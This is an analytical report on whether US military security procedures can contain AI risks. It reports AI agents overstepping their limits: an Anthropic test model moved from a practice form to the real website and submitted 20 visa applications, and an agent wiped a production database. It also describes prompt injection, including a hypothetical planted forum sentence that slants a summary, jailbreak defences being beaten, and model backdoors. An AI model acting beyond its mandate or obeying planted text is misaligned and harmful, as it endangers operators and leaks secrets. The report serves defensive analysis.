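# Whether existing security procedures can contain the risks of AI in military systems

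## The question and where AI now sits in military systems

Armed forces handle explosives, code books and nuclear warheads under security procedures, which are standing rules about who must check, approve or limit something before or during its use. Over the past year, the United States military has spread commercial artificial intelligence (AI) across its office computers, classified networks and targeting systems. Officials wrote many of the procedures that now apply to it with other technology in mind, and analysts disagree about whether those procedures can contain the risks. Containing a risk means keeping the chance and size of the harm within a limit that the responsible authority has accepted, rather than eliminating it.

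The US Department of Defense, which President Trump rebranded the Department of War in 2025, has a procedure for approving commercial cloud services. It sorts them by "Impact Level", and staff may store data on a service only after the service has cleared the level that matches the data. Under this procedure, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it allows for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The levels fall under the Defense Information Systems Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. The agency is an institution, meaning a lasting body with its own staff, mandate and powers, and it would still exist if the department rewrote the requirements for Level 5. Stricter rules and a new institution are therefore separate demands,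 and someone can accept one and reject the other.

### Three positions

What may be called the enforcement view holds that existing procedures suffice if commanders and officials apply them. On this view, an AI system is like any other software, or like a junior member of staff with limited permissions, and trouble starts when somebody skips a step. The extension view holds that the procedures have the right form but leave gaps where AI differs from older technology, and that existing bodies should fill those gaps with new checks. The new-institutions view holds that some of the risks lie beyond what existing bodies can check or compel, so states need to create new bodies, either domestic or international.

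Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the US Army's cyber command, comes close to the enforcement view when he says, "We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*). Pentagon officials leaned the same way in February 2026, saying that compliance with US law was enough and that extra rules from AI companies were unnecessary, according to a Reuters report cited in The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*.

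A practical example of the extension view is the guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, issued on May 1 with the National Security Agency and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. In it, existing agencies added advice about risks they regarded as new, including gaps in accountability. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls for "distinct and novel regulations" for weapons that depend on modern AI, with AI researchers involved throughout. It asks for new regulation more than for a new body, so its position is somewhere between the extension view and the new-institutions view.

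### The risks

The dispute concerns six kinds of harm.

- Secrets leak. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*: a model with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records works out which units will soon be unready, a fact that none of the records contains.
- An adversary tampers with the system. Someone plants a sentence in a document that a model will read, and the model follows it as an instruction.
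- The system malfunctions. A targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert, to take an example from Simmons-Edler and colleagues.
- A model pursues something its operators did not intend. During tests at the AI company Anthropic, a model with the task of filling in a practice copy of a government form moved to the real website when the copy failed, and 20 incomplete visa applications reached the State Department, as TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* recounts.
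- Authorised people misuse the system. An analyst with a valid login has a model search intelligence files for material on a neighbour.
- States escalate. An armed AI system on border patrol takes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

One event can involve several of these at once. On October 29, 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor working for the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a live system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), the contractor's credentials reportedly gave the agent administrative access for about two months, and it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. That website had a known flaw that could let attackers slip instructions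 to coding agents, though there is no public evidence that anyone did so. Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. If the report is right, an authorised person's misuse caused a leak and made tampering possible.

### Frontier models and AI agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Current frontier models are built around large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and produce text, software code and other material in response to a request. Their output is usually convincing and sometimes wrong. Which models count as frontier models also changes quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that he was buying from several companies at once because the leading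 company may change every month, or every week (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

An AI agent is a model connected to tools and memory that carries out many steps towards a goal without instruction at each step. The model proposes an action, such as a database search, and the surrounding software performs it and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished or something halts it. A chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it, but an agent bases its next step on the mistake, and by then the software may already have deleted a file or sent a message. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) includes the case of a company whose agent wiped a live production database.

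*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate. The model interprets inputs and selects actions. The agent is the model plus its memory, its tools and the loop that drives it. The deployed system consists of agents and human operators within an organisation. The distinction matters for every procedure discussed below, because an official can approve a model and still know little about the agent that someone later builds on it.

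### Current deployment

The widest use is on GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model and was intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. The department said 1.3 million people had used the portal as of May 1, and its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 1.7 million around the start of July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. By late September, the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, as Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more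 than 2 million users in one week*. Stanley has also spoken of extending the portal to higher classification levels.

The number of agents running there is harder to establish. The department announced "hundreds of thousands" in May, and Stanley put the figure at more than 100,000 custom agents two months later. An official told Vincent in September, "I can't build agents" on GenAI.mil, although the portal's task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July. Access may differ between offices, and many of the agents counted are probably saved instructions for routine paperwork with little power to act on other systems. Either way, the totals are a poor measure of how much staff have delegated to software.

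As late as February 2026, Claude was the only major chatbot available on classified networks, which it reached through other contractors. According to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, it was among the models inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, during strikes on Iran that began late that month. That account rests on press reports and does not establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike. On May 1, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data up to the secret level, and Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term. Some of the companies were still settling their contracts at the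 time.

After a dispute with Anthropic over contract limits, the department began removing Claude from these networks. Michael estimated on September 10 that 90% of the work had moved to other models, with Maven finished months earlier and the rest due by the end of the month. The models' uses on these networks are less clear. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted in May that the department had not plainly stated how it intended to use them. In July, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, pressed the department on misuse and on what it tells Congress and the public.

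Agent Network brings agents closest to the use of force. The Department of War announced it on June 25, 2026, as one of seven priority projects in its AI strategy, with Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, as contractors and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. According to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". In the same release, the department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that runs the project, describes its range in a project list as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking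 it. The two descriptions are compatible as long as a person makes each decision to strike, but they leave much of the work before that decision to software. A defence intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that even keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

AI agents already act on the Army's networks. Army Cyber Command began training them for a few specialist roles in April 2026 and has since planned a full cyber protection team of agents, as Eubank explained on October 12 in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). A human reviews all of their work for now, and the command intends to give them more autonomy as they prove reliable.

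The Pentagon has also begun using AI in the security procedures themselves. It is testing AI agents on parts of the paperwork for authorising software, and *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a trial that will give AI part of the work of managing classified information.

Richard and colleagues expect several other militaries to have tools comparable to Agent Network soon, if they are not building them already. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compiled a list of AI-enabled military systems from public data for 2019 to 2024. Its Chinese systems at the demonstration stage include ChatBIT, a command tool, and a patrol ship and drone carrier. The entries from NATO members other than the United States are Turkey's Kargu, a drone that crashes into its target, and Estonia's THeMIS ground vehicle, both in service. The list has no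 British systems. The data predate GenAI.mil and Agent Network, so the list is better evidence of who had AI in weapons by 2024 than of who now has frontier models on military networks.

### When a procedure contains a risk

A procedure contains a risk only if five conditions hold: the thing it controls can be specified, that thing stays the same after the check, its failures are visible, someone can stop it, and people actually apply a rule that covers it. The conditions on specification, stability and intervention draw on Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken all eight assumptions behind those practices.

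Testers can specify a system without listing everything it might do, if its limits are firm enough for a sample of its behaviour to represent the rest. Such limits are easy to set for a fuse but hard to set for an agent that chooses its own sources and tools. They are harder still to set for several agents working together, because the group may behave in ways that no single agent does alone.

Stability means that a system stays the same over time. A certificate issued in March is still good evidence in June if the system has not changed. An agent that stores what it has seen changes from week to week even when nobody alters its software, and a supplier may also replace its underlying model.

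Most procedures rely on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it, so failures have to be visible. A soldier can tell when a rifle jams, but a wrong target identification can look exactly like a right one. In the Accenture case, according to WIRED, the agent ran for about two months before anyone found it.

To stop a system, an operator needs time, an understanding of what it is doing and the authority to intervene. Being in the room does not guarantee any of these, and the operator has less time when agents pass work to one another.

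Finally, even well-written rules can't contain risks if people ignore them. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* points out that the department had already barred Claude when the contractor reportedly connected it. WIRED's sources said that Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours, but whether that duty applied has not been publicly settled.

The five conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a procedure could meet them all and still enforce a limit that an authority had set too high. They are also harder to meet for some of the six risks than for others. A military can at least try to write and enforce a rule about its own leaks, but half the danger of escalation lies in another state's systems, which the military cannot inspect or switch off.

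## Authorising software to run on military networks

Before an AI system may run on a US military network, an official must formally accept the risk of running it. This decision, called the authorisation to operate, comes near the end of the Risk Management Framework, a process in which a team chooses security controls, applies them, has someone assess them and then monitors them for as long as the system runs. A control is a single safeguard, such as a rule that locks an account after several failed logins. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, designed the framework to help federal agencies comply with information security law, years before anyone wanted to put a large language model on a classified network.

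In a hypothetical example, a military headquarters uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports for its analysts. The model comes from a commercial supplier and runs on a government cloud. It reads reports from a database and shows each summary to an analyst. It can't send messages, search the internet or change files.

### From category to signature

Before the first formal step, the programme manager has to find an authorising official, a senior government leader whose delegated authority covers the system. According to *Outpaced*, Carroll's 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), no accessible directory of these officials exists. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, with differing paperwork. The summariser may also need a separate authorisation from the intelligence agencies' side. Any system that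 handles Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that protects sources and methods, needs one, and raw intelligence usually falls into that category.

**Categorise.** The team rates how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality rates high for secret reports. Integrity should too, since a commander might act on an altered summary. Availability matters less if analysts can still open the originals. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) recommends that teams also check whether an AI system's outputs contain kinds of data that call for a different rating. For example, a summary of 50 reports could be more sensitive than any one of them.

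The team then selects safeguards, known as controls, from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000. Several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems. NIST expects organisations to tailor the list to their mission, but Carroll found that officials differ over which controls they insist on and rarely write down their preferences. Some want every applicable control in place at once, while others accept a few critical ones.

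**Implement.** An application designed for a platform that the government has already authorised can inherit more than 80% of its required controls, such as firewalls and identity checks, from that platform. The summariser's team would still have to decide who may query which reports, protect the model's files from alteration and log its use. It would also upload evidence of all this to a repository.

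**Assess.** An assessor checks whether the controls work as the team described. Carroll found that methods ranged from a phone call to a physical audit. In her hypothetical example, the assessor has one to two weeks and no familiarity with AI, and the engineers spend much of that time explaining the system in terms the assessor understands.

In the authorisation step, the evidence goes to the authorising official, who is often a general or a civilian of similar rank. This official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and can sign, sign with conditions or refuse. Outside contractors may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may accept the risk. The team lists any remaining known weaknesses in a plan with dates for fixing them.

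The official who signs an authorisation accepts the remaining risk of using a particular combination of people, procedures and technology on a particular mission, but does not certify the model itself. If a second headquarters wanted to use the same summariser to help choose targets, it would need a separate authorisation, since a mistake there could kill someone. An authorisation can last up to three years, though officials often grant shorter ones.

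**Monitor.** From then on, the team tracks changes, checks that the controls still work and reports problems. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll concludes that programmes rarely achieve it and that officials tend to look again only when the authorisation expires. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found a similar weakness in October 2026 when it surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten are a small sample of the more than 300 projects under way, and some were at an early stage, although monitoring is supposed to be planned from the start.

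### Continuous authorisation

Katie Arrington, a former acting chief information officer of the department, described the usual authorisation as "a snapshot in time" and pointed out that software changes with every patch. Under that process, a system may have to go back to the official after a significant change, but nobody has defined "significant" precisely.

Under continuous authorisation, officials approve the process that produces software instead of each new version. In 2018, they approved the development pipeline of the Air Force software unit Kessel Run, an automated sequence that builds, scans and tests each update. Any update that passed the pipeline's checks could go live without a new signature. In 2024, the department set criteria for all programmes seeking continuous authorisation. A programme must monitor its controls continuously, actively defend itself against attack and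 combine development, security and operations in one process. A broader reform, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct of September 2025, made automation and continuous monitoring general principles. Since September 2026, the pipelines themselves have also needed authorisation and monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

The arrangement is only as reliable as the pipeline's tests. If the summariser's login page is patched, an automated test can easily show whether it still keeps out unauthorised users. But a new version of the language model can pass every code scan and still leave out caveats that the old version kept. The official would find out only if the pipeline included a test for missing caveats.

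### What the control catalogue leaves out

Most of the controls in the catalogue protect the system around a model. They set who may log in, which outside systems may connect and what the system records, and they check whether anyone has altered a file. These controls matter a great deal for AI. Two of them, limits on external systems and the rule of least privilege (each user or program gets only the access it needs), apply directly to the reported Accenture incident. If that report is right, the catalogue already covered the problem and people failed to apply the controls.

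Other failures can happen while every control works. Even when an authorised analyst uses an intact model over an encrypted connection and the log is complete, the summariser might reverse the meaning of a report or leave out the sentence in which the source admits to guessing. It might also combine three facts that are harmless separately but secret together.

The Pentagon gives most of the responsibility for model errors, such as wrong summaries, to people other than the officials who authorise software. According to DoD's guide, authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. The guide sets no performance standards and refers readers to the department's testing rules and its toolkit for responsible AI. This division is sensible in that a cybersecurity official has no special ability to judge a summary of a report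 on artillery. But a wrong summary is one of the main harms a summariser can cause, and it is a security problem as well as a performance problem if an adversary can cause it on purpose.

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tried to make the catalogue fit AI better in *SAFE-AI*. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and wrote the paper partly because NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI systems. They identified 100 existing controls that AI may affect. For each threat they list, they name the relevant controls for a system's environment, software platform, model and data. They also give assessors interview questions and describe the risk that would remain after the controls were in place.

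If an AI model that summarises secret reports stays unchanged while it reads them, the reports can't leak through the model itself. But if the team trains the model further on those reports, everyone has to treat it as sensitive too, because a clever question might get it to reveal secrets from them. An assessor with experience only of ordinary software could easily miss this difference.

Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that even vigilant monitoring may miss data poisoning, the corruption of a model through its training data. They exclude reliability and explainability as matters outside security, and they leave the authorise and monitor steps largely unchanged. The second choice is hard to defend, because a system that behaves differently after approval causes problems at those two steps.

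### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read, is on MITRE's list of threats and is especially hard to fit into the authorisation process.

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. When somebody types a name into a well-written web form, the program passes it to the database in a slot reserved for data. If the person types a command to delete all records instead, the database stores the command as a name and deletes nothing. Programmers sometimes forget to use the slot, and attackers have exploited that mistake for decades, but the fix is well known and works every time.

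A language model has no separate slot for the text it is asked to summarise. When an analyst asks for a summary of a report, the software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the report into one sequence, and the model produces its answer from all of it. Developers can put markers around the report and train the model to ignore any commands inside. The training makes the model less likely to obey a planted command but can't rule it out, because the model has to read the report closely to summarise it, and it reads the command in the same way.

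Suppose an adversary knows that American analysts collect posts from a certain online forum. The adversary posts an account of troop movements there, with a sentence instructing any AI that reads it to describe the movements as a routine exercise. An analyst copies the post into a report, which the summariser then reads. The adversary has never accessed the network, and the finished summary looks like any other.

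Defences have often performed better in their inventors' tests than under a determined attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules). Most of these defences had reportedly stopped almost every attack in their inventors' tests. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human ingenuity, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The attackers had many attempts, and newer models may resist better, so 90% is not an estimate of the success rate against a military summariser in late 2026. But a test against known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an opponent who studies it first.

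Even a low success rate can be too high. If each planted sentence had a 1% chance of working and the attempts were independent, an adversary who planted 100 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and the adversary may never learn which one worked. But planting sentences takes little effort, and a foreign intelligence service can keep trying for a long time.

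For now, it is better to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to limit what it can do when that happens. The hypothetical summariser has no tools, so the worst a planted sentence can cause is a false or slanted summary, which an analyst can catch by opening the original. If the team later lets the model send email, the same sentence could cause it to send secret reports to a stranger. The existing catalogue covers such limits well, with controls on least privilege, information flow and outputs.

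This approach has two limits. The analyst wanted summaries to avoid reading all the originals, and will check fewer of the originals as trust grows. The restrictions also remove much of what makes an AI agent useful, because a team can't take away the tools from an agent whose job is to search databases and draft orders.

### How the Pentagon and Congress have extended the process

In the July 2025 guide, DoD divides an AI system into two parts. The infrastructure layer, meaning the servers and software that host the model, goes through the full framework and needs an authorisation. The model doesn't need its own authorisation and goes through a lighter review called Assess Only. The team adds the results of that review to the infrastructure's file, along with the model's source, training background and security test results. Tables in the guide match threats to controls and mark whether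 each control applies to the infrastructure, the model or both. The threats include injection attacks, floods of junk data and training that continues after deployment.

This division saves time, since authorising every model separately would give officials more work than they could handle. But it also means that the part that determines the content of the summaries gets the lighter review. According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation. A change in the level of risk should lead to one, and the authorising official makes the final decision. An official who sees the same servers, users and data after a change of model could reasonably conclude that little has changed.

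The guide is mostly advice. Each part of the Department of Defense (DoD) sets its own tolerance for risk and may adjust the guidance. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though organisations are supposed to use it in their annual reviews. Officials may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they record their reasons. DoD concedes that there is no single answer to what evidence is sufficient.

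Part of this advice has since become a rule. Under an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, the department may use AI services to develop proprietary software only if they meet the guide's cybersecurity requirements and have formal approval, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical for security or safety. More broadly, it requires the organisation responsible for each AI-enabled capability to work out the risks, check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation, according to Harper's (2026) *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If applied to the summariser, this requirement would cover its accuracy.

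Congress added requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must explicitly address prompt injection, along with jailbreaks, model tampering and data leaks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The secretary also had to review current practice, including the use of unauthorised AI software, and report to the armed services committees by August 31.

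Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public as of early December 2026, so contractors and outside researchers probably can't follow or criticise the policy. The report was still outstanding about three weeks before its deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The department may have met both deadlines without publishing anything, since the law only requires it to send the report to the committees.

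U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework to protect the AI systems that the department buys, including the numerical parameters of their models, from theft, tampering, insider threats and poisoned data. The most capable systems would face the strictest requirements. The framework must build on NIST's publications and the department's existing rules as far as possible, rather than replace them. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that it would reach companies through procurement regulations and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for checking contractors' security. The secretary must weigh the benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI down.

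Section 1513 requires a status update to Congress after 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework itself, and no framework appears to be public. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification scheme for a review aimed at reducing the burden on companies. Section 1513 remains in force, but the scheme is one of the frameworks that Congress wanted to extend, and its future is now uncertain.

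Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that the two sections could help the department prepare for insiders or outsiders who deliberately give a model harmful goals. An analysis in Lawfare identifies AI cybersecurity as one safety issue on which the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree. That makes a dispute over aims a less likely reason for the lack of a public policy.

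Some in the department have doubted that extending the old rules is the right approach. David McKeown, its chief information security officer at the time, told a MeriTalk forum that people "already despise" the existing compliance guidance and that AI needed "a higher-level construct". He preferred NIST's separate, voluntary framework for AI risks, which covers harms to people and organisations as well as breaches of security. His objection is reasonable, because failures such as misleading summaries are hard to assess with a cybersecurity checklist. However, an authorising official can keep a system off the network, and a voluntary framework gives nobody that power.

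### The cost of delay

Carroll describes an authorisation process so slow and repetitive that it harms security, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that the process misses AI failures. A former intelligence officer told her that fixes for known faults "were sitting on the shelf" awaiting authorisation, and believed that civilians had died as a result. An Amazon Web Services employee said that the long process can keep the company from giving government customers its more secure designs. On this account, every added control delays patches, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime.

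There is plenty of evidence that authorisation is slow, but it is weak. Carroll looked for government benchmarks and found none for the whole process or any step of it, so she relies on documents, news reports and practitioners' accounts. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and the claim about civilian deaths rests on one person's belief. Still, the practitioners agree that a company seeking its first authorisation spends a disproportionate share of the time before it implements any security controls, as it looks for an official, waits for access to a portal and tries to find out what the official wants.

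The months a system spends in the queue make nobody safer. The department could publish a directory of officials and a list of critical controls, as Carroll recommends, without weakening containment. Machine-readable evidence would also help, because officials could see a system's current condition instead of a file that went out of date in the queue. Faster approval also improves containment when a team has to repair a known flaw.

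Incentives are harder to fix. An authorising official is blamed for a breach but not for a delay, so asking for one more document is always the safe choice. Congress tried to correct this in Section 1521 of the same act, which requires timelines, appeals and written reasons for delays. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth goes further, treating the authorisation process itself as an operational risk, according to a January 2026 War Department release. If officials come to fear delay more than a breach, they will be biased towards approving software too readily.

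Faster authorisation weakens containment when it cuts the time assessors would have spent learning how a model behaves. An assessor who spends a week trying to get the summariser to follow planted instructions delays it by a week, but may find a problem that no document would have revealed. Few assessors could do this today, and the shortage of skilled people limits both speed and containment. Carroll points out that judging a model's training data or the limits of its behaviour takes different skills from completing a compliance file, and that assessors already struggle with ordinary cloud software. Giving them MITRE's 100 controls without more training or time would lengthen the queue and make the files look better without improving the assessments.

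Carroll proposes that AI agents, supervised by people, attack each system continuously once it meets the critical controls. This suits testing for prompt injection, because the agents can adapt their attacks to a defence and repeat them after every change of model. It also creates new dangers. Carroll acknowledges that a store of fresh vulnerabilities would be valuable to spies, and that supervisors may come to trust the agents too readily. The agents are also language models that read untrusted text, so a planted sentence could mislead them too.

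Carroll's proposal for automatic reciprocity is riskier for AI than for ordinary software. One valid authorisation would let a system in certain classes be used across the military services, with exclusions for nuclear command systems and other sensitive missions. For a payroll program, which does the same job everywhere, that would end much duplicated paperwork. But Carroll also argues that the same technology can be acceptable in one setting and insecure in another, and language models are an extreme case. A summariser that is safe in an office where analysts check the originals could be dangerous in a command post where nobody has time to. Reusing the evidence about its servers would save months at little risk, but the command post would still need to find out how its own staff use the summaries.

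## Secrecy rules, clearances and checks on suppliers

The official who authorises the hypothetical summariser relies on other people's earlier decisions about which reports are secret, which analysts may log in and which companies may sell the department a model. Those decisions came from three older procedures: classification, the vetting of people and the screening of suppliers. In each, an authority saves labour by checking a document, a person or a company carefully at the start, then relying on the result instead of checking everything that happens later. A language model can make that reliance unsafe, for a different reason in each case.

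### Classification and need-to-know

American officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much its disclosure could damage national security. A clearance makes someone eligible to read material up to a given level, but they also need a work-related reason to read it, a condition called need-to-know. The most sensitive subjects have compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who doesn't need to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology, however high her clearance.

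The procedure depends on secrets being kept in containers, such as a report with a marking, a computer file with a list of people who may open it, or a safe with a combination. Whoever controls the container then controls the secret, except for what cleared readers remember.

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model use secret files while keeping them in separate compartments. The model is not trained on the files. When an analyst working on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, a program searches only the documents she is allowed to read. It passes her question and the passages closest to it in meaning to the model, which uses those passages to write an answer. If she asks about sources in China, the search finds nothing because she isn't allowed to read those files, so the model has no information about the sources to reveal. Secure systems often erase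 the exchange when the session ends.

The order of these steps matters because, if the program searched every file and then told the model to withhold what the analyst may not see, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction, and a cleverly worded question might defeat it. The program must also search with the analyst's permissions, not its own. Developers may be tempted to give an AI agent a single account with access to everything any of its users could need, but an analyst could then get the agent to fetch a file she can't open herself. Computer security specialists have known about this mistake for decades, and the usual remedy, attaching the user's identity to every request, also works for AI.

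Even when a retrieval system works correctly, its answers still need a classification marking. Giving each answer the highest marking among its source documents is easy to automate, but that marking will be too low whenever the combined facts are more sensitive than any single source. People have always been able to combine facts this way, but a model lets any user do it in seconds.

Training a model on classified documents combines what it learns from them in one set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model predicts the text of the documents better. If the model learns the name of a source or the range of a radar, that fact is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so an administrator can't attach a permission to it. Every user queries the same weights. Raymond says that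 "compartmentalization goes out the window" when an assistant is trained on all of an agency's secrets.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, and Microsoft's researchers used specially chosen prompts to recover fragments of it from tampered models. A secret that recurs in hundreds of reports in the training data will probably surface in answers, while one from a single report may leave no usable trace. A security officer cannot list in advance which facts a user could extract.

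An agency could restrict a trained model to people with access to everything in its training data. This would keep users from seeing information they aren't permitted to see, but it would exclude most of the staff who might benefit. The agency could instead train a separate model for each set of permissions, but ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. It could also train one model to refuse questions outside the user's remit, but users might get around a refusal by rewording the question. Withdrawing a document is also harder once a model has been trained on it. An official can delete a document from a retrieval library, but reliably removing its influence from a trained model means going back to an earlier copy and training again.

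The Pentagon has nevertheless considered such training. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises plans that a US defence official disclosed to MIT Technology Review in March 2026. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train military versions of their models on material like surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, using a copy of the model in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon intended to test how well the models performed on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

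These safeguards mainly protect the secrets from the companies. They would do little in the case of the Iraq analyst, because she and the trained model would both be inside the classified network. Rules on who may use each model would have to cover her case, and the department does not appear to have published any.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that training on classified data has begun. The models that Vincent described in September as tuned for government run on the unclassified portal. The commercial models on classified networks may only be reading secret files, as they did before the plans came out.

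AI may soon also affect which information counts as secret. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. There is a good case for trying it. According to Lawrence, the Air Force has complained of outdated programs, high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mistakes but also produce them faster.

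The trial also matters for retrieval. A tired official who marks a report too low exposes only that report, but an automated system with a flawed rule could mark every report of the same kind too low. Any retrieval program that relies on the markings would then pass those reports to people who shouldn't have them.

### What an isolated network stops

The military keeps classified networks apart from the public internet, which makes it hard for an outside hacker to reach a model's files or the analysts' questions. The separation also prevents the model from sending data out, so a planted instruction to send secrets to a stranger fails. If the agent in the reported Accenture incident had been on a properly isolated network, it could not have sent the passwords outside that network.

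Isolating a network does not change what a model produces for authorised users. The summariser can misread a report just as badly on a sealed network, and a legitimate user can still ask it for material on a neighbour. If somebody tampered with the model before delivery, the tampering enters the network with the model's files, and the phrase that triggers it can arrive later in an ordinary intelligence report.

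The separation is also incomplete, because staff have to bring in reports, software patches and new versions of models. Each transfer could let in something harmful or give someone a chance to carry secrets out. Isolation makes it harder for the company that built the model to watch for misuse the way it does with commercial customers, unless the department lets cleared company staff do so.

### Vetting people and vetting agents

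Before someone receives a clearance, investigators check their finances, criminal record, foreign contacts and past conduct, and talk to people who know them. The applicant signs a secrecy agreement and knows that breaking it can lead to prison. After that, colleagues and further record checks may pick up warning signs, such as unexplained money or an interest in files unrelated to the job. These measures do not prove that a person is loyal. They work as well as they do because character changes slowly, most people have a good deal to lose, and one person can do only so much in a day without a colleague noticing.

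Eubank, the Army's cyber commander, treats each AI agent like a human operator. This works well for permissions, since an agent can have an account, a role and a list of files it can access, but much less well for vetting.

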